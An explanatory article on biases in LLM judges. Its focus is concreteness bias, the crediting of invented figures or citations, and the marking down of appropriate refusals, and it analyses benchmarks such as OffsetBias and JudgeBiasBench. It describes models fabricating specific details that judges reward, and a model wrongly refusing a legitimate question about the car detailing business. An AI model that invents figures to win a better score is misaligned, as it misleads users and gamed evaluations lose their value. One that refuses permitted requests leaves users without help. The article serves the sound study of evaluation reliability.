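# Concreteness bias and refusal grading in LLM judges

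## What an automated judge does and which refusals it has to grade

An LLM judge is a language model that scores or compares the answers of other language models. Developers use LLM judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because most open-ended questions have no answer key that a simple program could check. They use the verdicts to rank models, help pick the best of several drafts, and train models to produce more of whatever the judge scored highly. If a judge regularly gives credit for invented details, a model trained on its verdicts learns to invent them.

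Researchers suspect these judges of two related faults. One is concreteness bias, the tendency to credit an answer for specific details (numbers, sources, technical terms) whether or not they are correct. The other is a tendency to mark down answers that rightly hedge, ask for missing input or refuse. The two are hard to separate because an answer that declines to give a figure usually contains fewer figures.

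Suppose a user supplies a short text about a toolmaker that gives the company's revenue as $41.0 million in 2018 and $46.5 million in 2020 but omits 2019. The user asks what revenue was in 2019. One answer reads: "Revenue in 2019 was $43.2 million, up 5.4% on the previous year." The other reads: "The text does not give revenue for 2019." The percentage in the first answer is calculated correctly from a made-up revenue figure, which makes the answer look better checked than it is.

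The refusal is the right answer here. An answer is faithful when the supplied text supports every factual statement in it, and the $43.2 million figure fails that test even if it matches the company's accounts. In *Does Context Matter?*, Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025) treat refusing in such a case as a form of faithfulness, and add that a model should not refuse when the text contains the answer.

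### Three grading formats

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) defines the procedure in general terms. The judge receives the material to be graded and a context, usually a prompt with the grading criteria, and returns a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. If the person running the test leaves the text about the toolmaker out of that context, the judge cannot tell that 2019 is missing.

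Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, described three formats, and all three are still in use.

In pairwise grading, the judge sees two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, write this as (Q, R₁, R₂) → (C, V), where Q is the question, R₁ and R₂ are the responses, C is an optional explanation and V is the verdict. Some versions also allow a tie. With the revenue pair, the judge may compare the two answers with each other and neglect the text. Zheng and colleagues' default prompt lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider, without ranking them. The answer with the invented figure looks stronger on depth and detail, and probably on helpfulness. Only accuracy counts against it, and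 only if the judge checks the text for 2019.

In single-score grading, the judge sees one answer and returns a number, often from 1 to 10. This requires fewer judgments when there are many models to compare. Ten models need ten sets of scores, while comparing every pair of models takes 45 sets of verdicts. But the judge scores each answer without seeing the alternative. It might give the invented figure an 8, as a direct and complete reply, and the refusal a 3, for not providing what the user asked for. It might also give both a 7, in which case the scores don't show the important difference between them.

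In reference-based grading, the judge compares an answer with a known correct answer. This is the safest format for the revenue pair as long as the reference is "not stated in the text". But if whoever built the answer key took $44.1 million from the company's accounts, the refusal won't match the key, and a grader that can return only "correct" or "incorrect" will mark it wrong. Some graders have another label for answers that make no attempt. The invented figure differs from the key by about 2%, so a grader that tolerates rounding could pass it.

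### Prompted judges, fine-tuned judges and reward models

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of model used as judges. One is the prompted judge, a general model such as GPT-4o that receives grading instructions but no extra training. Its user can change the grading criteria by rewriting the prompt.

A fine-tuned judge is a model given further training in judging, using human preferences or verdicts from a stronger "teacher" model. In the common recipe that Singh and colleagues describe, the teacher grades many pairs of responses for which the developers already know the right verdict. The developers then train the judge to imitate the teacher's correct outputs, or to prefer them to the incorrect ones. The judge can learn only from the cases in its training set, so if a refusal rarely deserves to win in those cases, training does little to make the judge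 pick one.

A reward model gives an answer a single score, usually to train another model, and typically offers no explanation. To compare two answers, a researcher scores both and picks the one with the higher score. A reward model might give 2.1 to the answer with the invented figure and 0.4 to the refusal, and the researcher couldn't tell from the output whether the gap came from the figure, the length or the tone.

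### Why studies run each pair twice

A judge that reads two answers in sequence can be swayed by their order. Zheng and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, once in each order. Both times it preferred the answer that came first and said that answer was more detailed.

The usual safeguard is still to run every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark on advertising in model answers, ran its full evaluation this way for each judge. Studies differ in how they use the two verdicts. The strictest common measure is consistent accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the right answer in both orders. A judge that chooses at random is right half the time in each order, so it scores ½ × ½, or 25%.

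A score below 25% is possible, and it can come about in different ways. Take a large set of pairs like the revenue one, where the refusal is always the right answer:

| The judge's habit | Accuracy, averaged over the two orders | Consistent accuracy | Same answer picked in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips a coin | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Always picks whichever answer comes first | 50% | 0% | 0% |
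| Always picks the answer with a figure in it | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Always picks the refusal | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Consistent accuracy alone cannot distinguish a judge that chooses by position from one that chooses by figures, so Xu and colleagues also report consistency, shown in the last column. The judge in the bottom row, which picks every refusal, looks perfect on these pairs but would score zero on pairs where the text does contain the answer, so a fair test needs both kinds.

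Consistent accuracy also tends to be lower than ordinary accuracy for judges that are well above chance. A judge that is right 70% of the time in each order can have a consistent accuracy anywhere from 40%, if its mistakes in the two orders fall on different pairs, to 70%, if they fall on the same pairs.

Other scoring rules have different chance baselines. Tan and colleagues count a win in one order and a tie in the other as a win. A judge that chose at random among "first", "second" and "tie" would get three of the nine possible combinations right, or 33%. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) averages the two runs in its pairwise test, which keeps chance at 50%. Comparing percentages across studies therefore requires knowing which scoring rule each study used.

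Swapping the order of the answers exposes position effects but doesn't address a bias toward specific figures, because a judge that favors the answer with the $43.2 million figure will favor it in either position.

### The kinds of refusal

"Refusal" covers several different acts, and a judge may grade one fairly and another badly. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) divides refusals into those where the model is unable to do what the user wants and those where it should not. Most of the responses below are "cannot" refusals. Declining a harmful request is a "should not" refusal, and a hedge is strictly not a refusal.

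| Response | Example | What makes it appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing because the supplied text lacks the answer | "The text does not give revenue for 2019." | The text really does omit it |
| Asking for missing input | "How much does your dog weigh?" | No good answer is possible without it |
| Admitting ignorance of a fact | "I don't know who won that award in 2010." | The model would otherwise be guessing |
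| Declining a harmful request | "I won't help you get into your neighbour's email." | The request would cause harm or break the rules |
| Declining for lack of a capability | "I can't produce images, so I can't draw that diagram." | The model lacks the tool or skill |
| Hedging an answer that is still given | "I'm not sure, but the next prime after 50 is 53." | The doubt is genuine |

The dog example comes from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025). A user has a prescription for 5 mg of a drug per kilogram and asks how much to give, without stating the animal's weight. *AbstentionBench* separates questions like this, which one more detail would make answerable, from questions that nobody can answer however much detail the user adds. Both kinds count as unanswerable, but they call for different responses, and a good response to the dog question asks for the animal's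 weight.

The right-hand column is the difficult part for a judge because the evidence is in a different place each time. To grade the revenue refusal, the judge has to search a text. For the dog, it has to detect that the request is missing information. Grading an admission of ignorance depends on whether the other model could have answered, which the judge cannot observe. "I don't know" may be honest but still a poor answer if a competent model should have been able to answer. The verdict on a harmful request depends on a policy, and reasonable people disagree about where policies should draw the line. A claim of incapacity may be true of one model and false of another that has an image tool.

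These kinds overlap. A text-only model asked for an obscene picture could decline because it can't make pictures or because the content is obscene, so von Recum and colleagues gave up trying to make their categories mutually exclusive. The stated reason for a refusal can also differ from the real one. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore label what a response does separately from the reason it gives (incapacity, the provider's policy, ethics or none). They judge what a response does by whether it delivers what the user asked for, even if it claims the opposite.

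That rule matters most for hedges. *AbstentionBench* defines abstention broadly enough to include caveats and expressions of uncertainty, so some hedged answers count as abstentions. For grading, it is more useful to treat a hedged answer as substantive, meaning that it attempts the question, because its content can still be right or wrong. "I'm not sure, but the next prime after 50 is 53" is correct despite the hedge. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* includes an answer that begins by saying it has no definitive answer, then names the character and the actor the user asked about. A judge that relied on the first few words would classify it as a refusal.

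A refusal can be wrong, and a judge is right to mark it down when it is. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance* (2024), an account by the research institute Ai2 of when models should decline, gives the example of a model that rejects a question about how to break into the car detailing business because it sounds like a question about breaking into cars. The complaint against LLM judges concerns only appropriate refusals, where the evidence, the input or the rules do not allow a good answer.

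### When detail deserves credit

Judges are often right to prefer specific answers. If a user asks when a treaty came into force, a judge should score the correct date above "some time ago". Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, treat an answer that gives only the year as incomplete when the question asks for month and year. The grading instructions in *SimpleVQA* (2025), a set of questions about images, are stricter. Where the reference height is 3,518 metres, "approximately 3500 meters" does not count as an attempt.

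In those cases the question requires the detail, and the grader checks it against something. Specificity becomes spurious when credit for it no longer depends on that check. One test is to replace the correct date with a wrong one in the same format. The score should drop, and if it doesn't, the judge is giving credit for the look of the information rather than the information itself. The same applies to a citation to a paper that does not exist, or a technical term that adds nothing.

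A judge that cannot check an answer has some reason to favor exact figures. People who give an exact figure have often looked it up, so detail is weak evidence of knowledge. It is much weaker evidence when it comes from a language model, which can produce an exact figure as easily as a vague one. In the revenue case, this reason does not apply because the judge can check the answer against the text.

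The order in which a judge applies its criteria can decide the verdict before the judge considers detail. Xu and colleagues put the validity of a refusal first, then faithfulness, completeness and conciseness, so the invented figure loses at the first step. Tan and colleagues put following the user's instructions first, correctness second and style third. They would have a judge prefer "Barcelona" to "1+1=2" as an answer to a question about the capital of Spain, because "Barcelona" is at least an attempt to answer. They devised this order for questions with a known correct answer, where it makes sense. Applied literally to the toolmaker example, it could favor the answer that gives $43.2 million, because the refusal is not an attempt to answer.

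A refusal can also be specific. "The text gives $41.0 million for 2018 and $46.5 million for 2020, but nothing for 2019" contains more figures than the invented answer, and all of them are in the text.

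## The 2024 study that named concreteness bias

Park, Jwa and colleagues introduced the term "concreteness bias" in *OffsetBias* (2024). They worked at the research arm of NCSOFT, a South Korean games company, and wanted to train a small judge that could compete with large commercial models. Earlier researchers had shown that judges favor longer answers and answers in a particular position. Park and colleagues wanted to know what else in the wording of a bad answer could make a judge prefer it.

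### From judge errors to six biases

The researchers first collected mistakes by running six judges on existing sets of answer pairs in which one answer was clearly better. Four were general models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Llama 3), and two were fine-tuned judges (Prometheus 2 and Auto-J). One of the sets, LLMBar, includes many pairs in which the bad answer looks polished but doesn't follow the instruction.

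The researchers then looked at the pairs the judges got wrong and guessed what made the bad answer attractive. To test a guess, they found or wrote more pairs with the same feature. They kept the guess if the judges consistently did worse on the new pairs, and dropped it if most judges didn't.

Park and colleagues rejected some plausible guesses about judges' biases. One question asked for the area of a triangle with a base of 5 cm and a height of 6 cm. One answer gave the correct "15cm²", and the other gave 30 square centimeters in a full sentence. Judges seemed to prefer the wrong answer, perhaps because it repeated words from the question, but further examples did not support this. Park and colleagues also rejected the guesses that judges prefer bullet points or a friendly tone. They set no numerical cut-off for keeping a guess, so another team using the same method might have ended up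 with a somewhat different list.

Six biases survived:

| Bias | What the judge wrongly prefers | Pairs in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The longer answer | 17 |
| Concreteness | An answer with sources, numbers or technical terms | 14 |
| Empty reference | Invented content about a text the user never supplied | 13 |
| Content continuation | Text that carries on the user's passage instead of doing the task | 12 |
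| Nested instruction | An answer to a question inside the user's passage instead of the main request | 12 |
| Familiar knowledge | A well-known fact or idiom that doesn't fit the request | 12 |

Park and colleagues define concreteness bias as the tendency to "assign greater credibility to responses with specific details". This definition does not require the details to be wrong. But they count a judge as failing only when style affects its verdict more than serious errors do, so in their test pairs the answer with the details is also the wrong answer.

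One pair concerns the question "Is exercise good for mental health?" The wrong answer cites a 2019 study published by the APA, which supposedly found that at least 200 minutes of vigorous exercise a week reduces symptoms and can even cure the problem. The right answer says that regular exercise can improve mental health and suggests trying it. Park and colleagues print the verdicts of six existing judges on this pair, and only GPT-4o chose the right answer. Auto-J's long explanation credited the study under five headings, including accuracy. Auto-J could not look the study up, and it did not object to the claim of a cure.

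Empty reference bias can appear when a user asks for a summary but forgets to attach the text. A good answer asks for the text or says it can't be sure what the user means, while a weak model may summarize a text it made up. A judge with this bias prefers the made-up summary. The code repository for NCSOFT's *OffsetBias* contains a short example in which the user writes only "explain like im 5". One answer describes some research on prostate cancer in mice in a child's terms, and the other asks what it should explain.

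A judge needs no outside knowledge to get such a pair right, because the request alone shows that there is no text for the made-up answer to describe correctly. The exercise pair is harder in this respect because the judge has to know something about exercise and mental health to see that the claim goes too far.

### Eighty pairs, each shown twice

Park and colleagues turned their examples into a test set of 80 pairs called EvalBiasBench. They took some pairs from existing sets and edited or wrote others, until they all agreed that the right answer was objectively better and the wrong one showed the intended bias.

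Detailed answers tend to be longer, so a test of concreteness can easily become a test of length. The researchers grouped LLMBar pairs by the relative length of the two answers and tested one of their own judges on each group. Length seemed to affect the verdicts once the bad answer was more than twice as long as the good one, so they edited the pairs in every category except length to keep either answer from being twice as long as the other. This limits the influence of length but doesn't remove it. In the exercise pair, the wrong answer has 27 words and the right one has 16.

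Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, giving 160 verdicts per judge. The accuracy figures count all of these verdicts, so chance is 50%. The table shows results for six general and fine-tuned judges, with approximate 95% confidence intervals in parentheses.

| Judge | Concreteness (14 pairs) | Empty reference (13 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 92.9% (69–99) | 50.0% (26–74) |
| Llama-3-70B | 89.3% (64–97) | 65.4% (39–85) |
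| Phi-3-medium | 78.6% (52–92) | 15.4% (4–42) |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.7% (36–81) | 30.8% (13–58) |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 42.9% (21–67) | 3.8% (0–28) |
| PandaLM, an early fine-tuned judge | 14.3% (4–40) | 7.7% (1–33) |

Scores far below 50% are the clearest evidence of bias. Mixtral got one of its 26 empty reference verdicts right, so it chose the invented content in both orders for 12 of the 13 pairs. A judge that guessed or chose by position would be very unlikely to do that.

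GPT-4o's 50% is harder to interpret, because GPT-4o could have got half the pairs right in both orders or chosen by position every time. On the other test sets that Park and colleagues used, it gave the same verdict in both orders about 86% of the time, so position probably explains only a small part of the result.

These figures don't estimate how often judges go wrong in ordinary use. The authors chose pairs that illustrate known failures, and GPT-3.5 was one of the judges whose failures they had studied. They also acknowledge that people wrote some of the misleading answers and that models may seldom produce similar ones. They did not test the same wrong answers with the details removed, so a judge may have gotten some concreteness pairs wrong only because it missed the error. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) later made a more controlled comparison.

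Concreteness bias is probably not a product of hand-picked examples. *BiasScope* (2026), which searches for judge biases automatically, found related biases in the model Qwen3-8B, including a preference for elaborate detail that doesn't improve accuracy and a preference for specific, actionable advice where the situation might call for caution.

### How much 14 pairs can establish

The confidence intervals in the table are wide because the samples are small. GPT-4o's 92.9% on concreteness is 26 correct verdicts out of 28, but these come from only 14 pairs, each judged in both orders. A judge that misses an error in one order will often miss it in the other, so the second verdict adds less information than a new pair would. It is therefore safer to treat the sample size as 14.

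A standard way to calculate an interval for a small sample is the Wilson formula. If p is the observed accuracy, n the number of pairs and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For GPT-4o, p = 0.929 and n = 14, which gives:

(0.929 + 0.137 ± 0.192) ÷ 1.274

The range runs from about 69% to about 99%, so the judge might get nearly every such pair right or almost a third of them wrong. Treating all 28 verdicts as independent would narrow the range only to 77–98%.

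The same calculation puts GPT-3.5 between 36% and 81% on concreteness and Mixtral between 21% and 67%. Both ranges include 50%, so neither result rules out guessing. PandaLM's range only goes up to 40%, which suggests a real preference for the wrong answers. The data also support a difference between GPT-4o and PandaLM, but don't establish the order of judges with similar scores. These ranges somewhat understate the uncertainty, because the formula assumes a random sample of pairs and these pairs were selected by hand.

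### Good at one, bad at the other

Judges that do well on concreteness often do badly on empty reference. Phi-3-medium, a fairly small Microsoft model, scored 78.6% on concreteness and 15.4% on empty reference. The reward model Starling-RM-34B showed the reverse pattern, with 57.1% on concreteness and 84.6% on empty reference.

The most informative case is a judge that Park and colleagues trained themselves. They trained one version of Llama-3-8B on about 268,000 examples of ordinary preference data, a mixture of scored answers and pairwise choices, and a second version on the same data plus counter-examples to the biases.

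| Version of Llama-3-8B | Concreteness | Empty reference |
|---|---|---|
| No judge training | 53.6% (15 of 28 verdicts) | 61.5% (16 of 26) |
| Ordinary preference data | 92.9% (26 of 28) | 34.6% (9 of 26) |
| Ordinary data plus counter-examples | 100% (28 of 28) | 92.3% (24 of 26) |

Ordinary training almost eliminated the errors on concreteness, but the judge became worse at recognizing when a request for missing input was the better answer. The improvement on concreteness is large enough to take seriously even with 14 pairs, but the decline on these empty-reference pairs is less certain. Park and colleagues compare judges with a two-proportion z-test, which requires a value of about 1.96 for significance. The test gives 1.94 for this decline if all 26 verdicts count as independent, and 1.37 if only the 13 pairs do.

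If the fall is real, the training data may explain it. Park and colleagues note that GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in existing judges' training sets, and that the preferred answers in those sets tend to be longer. A judge trained this way may learn to favor full answers. The ordinary data did include safety comparisons, where declining is often right, but a judge can learn from these to favor refusals of harmful requests without learning to favor responses that ask for a missing attachment.

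The grading prompt may also have contributed. For most of the data, the judge had to consider first how honestly, precisely and closely an answer followed the instruction, and then qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail. Like Tan and colleagues' order of criteria, this order can favor a made-up summary over a clarifying question, unless the judge notices that the text is missing.

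Gu and colleagues later ran the same 80 pairs on ten models, including four reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. All four did well on concreteness, scoring from 89.3% to DeepSeek-R1's 100%. On empty reference, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Thinking scored 50.0%, o1-mini 53.9% and o3-mini 73.1%. The extra reasoning evidently did not ensure that a model gave the missing text enough weight.

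In their tests, Mixtral scored 78.6% on concreteness and 42.3% on empty reference, compared with 42.9% and 3.8% in the original study. The pairs were the same, so the difference must come from the prompt, the settings or the exact model version. A score on EvalBiasBench therefore applies only to the judge and set-up tested, and Mixtral's 3.8% is not a fixed property of the model.

Gu and colleagues also tried repeated judging. GPT-3.5 scored 23.1% on empty reference both with one verdict per question and with the majority of five. Voting helps when errors are random, but a judge that consistently prefers invented content makes the same error in most rounds.

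Park and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024, and even the newest models in the later run date from early 2025. They found some advanced commercial models more robust and expected that future open models might be too. Their percentages are therefore a poor guide to how current judges perform.

### Training on counter-examples

The set of counter-examples, also called OffsetBias, contains 8,504 pairs, about 3% of the enlarged training set. In each pair, the bad answer has a serious error but also qualities that tend to appeal to judges. Training on these pairs teaches the judge to reject such answers.

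Park and colleagues first asked GPT-4 to write wrong answers that displayed a particular bias. It was hard to get answers of the right difficulty this way, so they used two methods that instead specified the kind of error to make and let the attractive style arise unprompted.

The first method produces off-topic answers. GPT-4 turns the user's request into a similar but different one and answers that, which gives the bad answer. The good answer, to the original request, comes from a weaker model or an existing dataset. In one example, the user asks for ten ways to conserve energy. The good answer is a plain list of energy-saving tips, and the bad one is a longer, more detailed list of ways to save water. This method supplied 3,062 pairs.

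For the other 5,442 pairs, GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus answered the original request but deliberately included a fault, such as a false claim, an omission or a digression. One answer about creating an online store names suitable platforms and payment options, but begins by saying the user needs a physical storefront.

The researchers then removed pairs that both GPT-3.5 and the judge trained on ordinary data had graded correctly, because these were too easy. An earlier check had removed pairs where the bad answer turned out to be right or the off-topic request wasn't really different. Together, the two steps removed about 60% of the generated pairs.

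Neither method targets missing attachments, yet accuracy on empty reference was 92.3% with the counter-examples and 34.6% without them. The difference is convincing even with only 13 pairs. The off-topic pairs may be responsible, because a made-up summary is also a fluent answer to something the user didn't ask. Park and colleagues suggest more broadly that the judge may have learned to pay attention to errors, or to reject text that resembles GPT-4's writing.

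The second possibility is that the judge may have learned to choose whichever answer looked less like the work of a strong model. This could have worked in training because GPT-4 wrote 88% of the bad answers in the set and Claude 3 Opus wrote the rest. Some evidence suggests that the judge learned more than this. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, which were not designed to mislead, its accuracy was 86.5%, compared with 81.5% for the version trained without counter-examples. On MT-Bench, a set of general questions, it agreed with human choices 77.9% of the time, compared with 73.7%. A judge that had only switched to preferring plain answers would probably have done worse on both.

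Counter-examples helped a reward model less. Park and colleagues trained a new one on the counter-examples and a sample of an existing model's training data, then merged the two models. The merged model scored lower than the existing one on empty reference (46.2% versus 53.8%) and concreteness (92.9% versus 100%). Since the order of the answers doesn't affect a reward model, each drop represents a single pair. The counter-examples didn't help with missing input here, but one pair is too little to show that they did harm.

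Other changes in the reward model were larger. Its accuracy on length bias rose from 41.2% to 82.4%, while its accuracy on familiar knowledge fell from 91.7% to 58.3%. Park and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that their method may not cover every bias.

OffsetBias also warns that a collection of counter-examples "naturally introduces a bias in the opposite direction", and recommends using its own only to supplement other training data. EvalBiasBench can't detect a resulting bias against detailed answers, because the detailed answer is never the right one in its concreteness pairs.

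The judge did well on refusals involving missing attachments, but its consistent accuracy was only 11.2% when Xu and colleagues later tested it on unanswerable questions.

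## Adding details to the worse answer: a controlled test on eighteen judges

EvalBiasBench doesn't include the same wrong answers without the details, so it can't show whether the details swayed a judge or the judge just missed the error. Hongli Zhou and colleagues at Harbin Institute of Technology made answer pairs with and without the added details for *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve biases, including concreteness. They ran it on seven prompted judges, four fine-tuned judges and seven reward models.

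### Bias and error

Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias from error. Let I be the user's instruction, R₁ and R₂ the two answers, and Q(I, R) the quality of an answer to that instruction. An ideal judge's verdict J depends only on quality:

J = f(Q(I, R₁), Q(I, R₂))

In practice, the verdict may also depend on features Z of each answer that don't affect its quality, such as tone or formatting, and on the context C, such as a note in the prompt about which answer most people prefer:

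J = f(Q(I, R₁), Q(I, R₂), Z₁, Z₂, C)

A judge is biased if changing Z or C systematically shifts its verdicts while Q stays the same. It makes an error if it misjudges Q because it lacks the knowledge or reasoning ability. For example, a judge that prefers an answer giving the square root of 36 as 7 has made an error, provided the answer's style didn't sway it. Zhou and colleagues argue that familiar knowledge bias, one of the six biases Park and colleagues list, is an error rather than a bias, because the judge has failed to notice a misunderstanding in the answer.

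Details are harder to fit into this scheme than tone. A figure is part of what an answer claims, so adding a wrong one lowers the answer's quality as well as changing its style. In Zhou and colleagues' illustration, the worse answer claims that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The detailed version claims that "0.110 is 0.20 greater than 0.90", which adds a second mistake and should make the pair easier for a judge that checks the figures. Removing correct details from the better answer makes the pair harder, and if the user needed those details, a judge may have a good reason to change its verdict.

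### From 500 pairs to 362

Zhou and colleagues built and ran the concreteness test in four steps:

1. They drew 500 pairs from HelpSteer3-Preference, a collection in which people have marked the better of two answers. They left out pairs in which the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.
2. Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote both answers. It removed or toned down specific details in the better answer and added some to the worse one, while keeping the rest as close to the original as possible.
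3. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger model, compared the rewritten answers. The researchers kept a pair only if Gemini chose the answer that people had originally preferred, which left 362 pairs.
4. Each judge graded the original pairs and the rewritten ones, and the researchers counted the correct verdicts that became wrong.

Two PhD students checked a sample of the finished pairs, including 12 from the concreteness test. In all 12, the rewrite had added details and the better answer was still better. With so few pairs, though, the true share of pairs that meet both conditions could be as low as 76%, by the Wilson formula.

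The result for each judge is its bias sensitivity rate (BSR). For pair i, let yᵢ be the answer people preferred, aᵢ the judge's choice on the original pair and bᵢ its choice on the rewritten pair. Then:

BSR = (number of pairs with aᵢ = yᵢ and bᵢ ≠ yᵢ) ÷ (number of pairs with aᵢ = yᵢ)

The researchers try to keep errors out of their measure of bias by excluding from the rate any pairs that the judge got wrong from the start.

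### Five reversals or 175

Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose correctly on about 287 of the 362 original pairs and reversed about 5 of those verdicts after details were added to the worse answer. Auto-J, a fine-tuned judge, chose correctly on about 233 and reversed about 175.

The table also shows two related tests from the same benchmark. One gives the worse answer a more confident tone (351 pairs), to test for what Zhou and colleagues call assertiveness bias. The other gives it citations or other appeals to authority (380 pairs). All figures in the table are percentages.

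| Judge | Type | Accuracy on original concreteness pairs | BSR: details | BSR: confident tone | BSR: authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | Prompted | 79.0 | 1.4 | 9.0 | 5.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Prompted | 79.3 | 1.7 | 5.9 | 3.1 |
| o4-mini | Prompted | 84.0 | 5.6 | 10.3 | 5.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted | 82.9 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 10.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 68.5 | 12.5 | 17.7 | 12.9 |
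| Qwen2.5-7B | Prompted | 62.7 | 15.9 | 23.3 | 20.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | Prompted | 66.3 | 45.5 | 35.3 | 28.2 |
| Selene Mini (8B) | Fine-tuned | 73.5 | 25.9 | 43.8 | 21.6 |
| JudgeLM-7B | Fine-tuned | 55.0 | 30.7 | 26.3 | 28.9 |
| Prometheus-7B | Fine-tuned | 60.8 | 68.6 | 68.4 | 62.5 |
| Auto-J-13B | Fine-tuned | 64.4 | 75.1 | 45.5 | 42.4 |

The seven reward models ranged from 7.8% to 38.2% on details, 6.3% to 28.1% on confident tone, and 3.5% to 12.4% on authority.

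These samples are much larger than the 14 concreteness pairs in EvalBiasBench, so the intervals are narrower. The Wilson intervals for the rate on details are 0.7% to 4.0% for Claude, 7% to 14% for DeepSeek-R1, and 69% to 80% for Auto-J.

Every fine-tuned judge did worse on the details test than every prompted judge except GPT-3.5. Zhou and colleagues suggest that current fine-tuning practices may teach judges to rely on superficial cues. Size could also explain the gap, since the fine-tuned judges have 7 to 13 billion parameters and Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-R1 are many times larger. The gap is smaller between models of similar size, such as the prompted Qwen2.5-7B (15.9%) and the fine-tuned Selene (25.9%).

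Fine-tuning itself is probably not the problem. Selene is a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B, and its overall rate across all twelve biases was 23.9%, compared with 31.6% for Llama 3.1 8B, which had no judge training. Training the model to judge seems to have made it less biased in this case, although the comparison doesn't isolate concreteness. Two reward models from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, both with 8 billion parameters, had rates below 8% on details, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to larger and cleaner training data.

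The strongest judges were less affected by added details than by a confident tone. Kimi-K2's reversal rate was 1.4% for details and 9.0% for tone. The tone test also made the better answer sound less certain, so some of those reversals may come from judges marking down that answer rather than rewarding the worse one for its confidence.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that reasoning helps judges resist bias, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini as examples. The concreteness results support this only weakly. Kimi-K2, which is not on their list of reasoning models, had the lowest rate, about a seventh of DeepSeek-R1's.

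Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) made a cleaner comparison in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* by switching reasoning on and off in a single small model, Qwen 3 4B. When they padded the worse answer with extra words, the judge's consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. This supports the conclusion about reasoning, but it is only indirect evidence about concreteness, because padding adds length rather than specific claims.

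### Reversals that have nothing to do with detail

The bias sensitivity rate counts every correct verdict that becomes wrong, whatever the cause. Some judges change their verdict when they see the same pair again, and a judge that flipped a coin each time would have a rate of 50%. Chance alone can't explain Auto-J's 75.1%, and Claude's 1.7% is too low for either chance or bias to have had much effect. Rates in between could be partly due to chance.

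One remedy is to count reversals in both directions. If they are only random close calls, about as many wrong verdicts should become correct as the other way round. Zhou and colleagues report these counts as totals, over all twelve biases for Claude and Auto-J and over the nine that apply to reward models for Skywork:

| Judge | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct | Net loss in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
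| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 384 | 291 | 2.1 points |
| Auto-J | 1,149 | 201 | 21.0 points |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 288 | 243 | 1.5 points |

They compare the two counts, b and c, with McNemar's test, which calculates (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c). A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Claude's result is 12.5, but the Skywork reward model's is only 3.6, even though its overall bias sensitivity rate is 11.4%. A rate of that size therefore doesn't by itself establish a bias. There are no separate b and c counts for concreteness, so nobody can apply this check to figures such as DeepSeek-R1's 10.0%.

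The filter may have removed some of the pairs most likely to mislead a strong judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 138 of the 500 rewritten pairs (28%). In some of them, the rewrite had probably improved the worse answer, and in others the human label may have been doubtful. But Gemini would also have rejected any pair where the added details led it to prefer the answer humans had labeled worse.

This could have a large effect on the low rates. Suppose Claude would have judged 100 of the rejected pairs correctly before the rewrite and reversed its judgment on 30 of them afterwards. Its rate would then be 35 out of 387, or 9%, rather than 1.7%. These numbers are hypothetical, but they show that the test is better at showing that a judge is weak than that it is strong. Auto-J's result is much more reliable, because including any plausible number of rejected pairs would not make it look resistant.

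As in EvalBiasBench, the details are always in the worse answer, so a judge that penalizes details would look unbiased. Such a penalty could explain some of Claude's 291 changes from wrong to correct, although the filter and ordinary inconsistency could also have produced them.

### Training judges on detailed bad answers

Zhou and colleagues also tried to reduce the biases through training. They had GPT-4o add new bad answers to ordinary preference pairs, each with subtle errors and a prominent feature such as specific details or a confident tone. GPT-4o then checked whether the good answer was still better, and they removed the 11.9% of new examples that failed this check.

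To make Qwen2.5-7B a judge, they first trained it to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples for each bias. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on many more pairs, giving a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, and deducting 0.5 for output in the wrong format.

Reward models don't write out their reasoning, so these needed another method. For each question, the model scores the good answer r⁺, the ordinary bad answer r⁻ and one or more bad answers r̃ with a biasing feature. With s for the score and τ for a constant that the researchers set to 0.5, the training minimizes:

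Loss = −log [exp(s(r⁺)/τ) ÷ (exp(s(r⁺)/τ) + exp(s(r⁻)/τ) + Σ exp(s(r̃)/τ))]

Suppose the good answer scores 2.0, the ordinary bad answer 1.0, and a bad answer with invented figures 1.8. The fraction is then 0.55 and the loss 0.59. If the answer with invented figures drops to 0.5, the fraction rises to 0.84 and the loss falls to 0.17. Training therefore lowers the score of any bad answer that scores close to the good one.

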